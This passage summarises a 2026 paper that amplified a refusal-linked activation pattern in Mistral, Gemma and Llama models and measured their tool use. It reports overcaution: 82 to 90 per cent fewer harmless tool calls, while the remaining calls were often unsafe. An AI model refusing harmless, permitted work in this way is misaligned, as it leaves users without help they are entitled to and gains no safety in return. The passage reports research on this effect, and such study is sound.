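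*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested a form of caution about as general as a novelty alarm. The paper strengthened a single pattern in a model's internal activity that is linked to refusing. At the highest setting that left the output coherent, Mistral, Gemma and Llama models made 82 to 90 per cent fewer harmless tool calls. Across the three such interventions the paper tested, whenever a model still used tools on more than a tenth of requests, at least half of its calls were unsafe.
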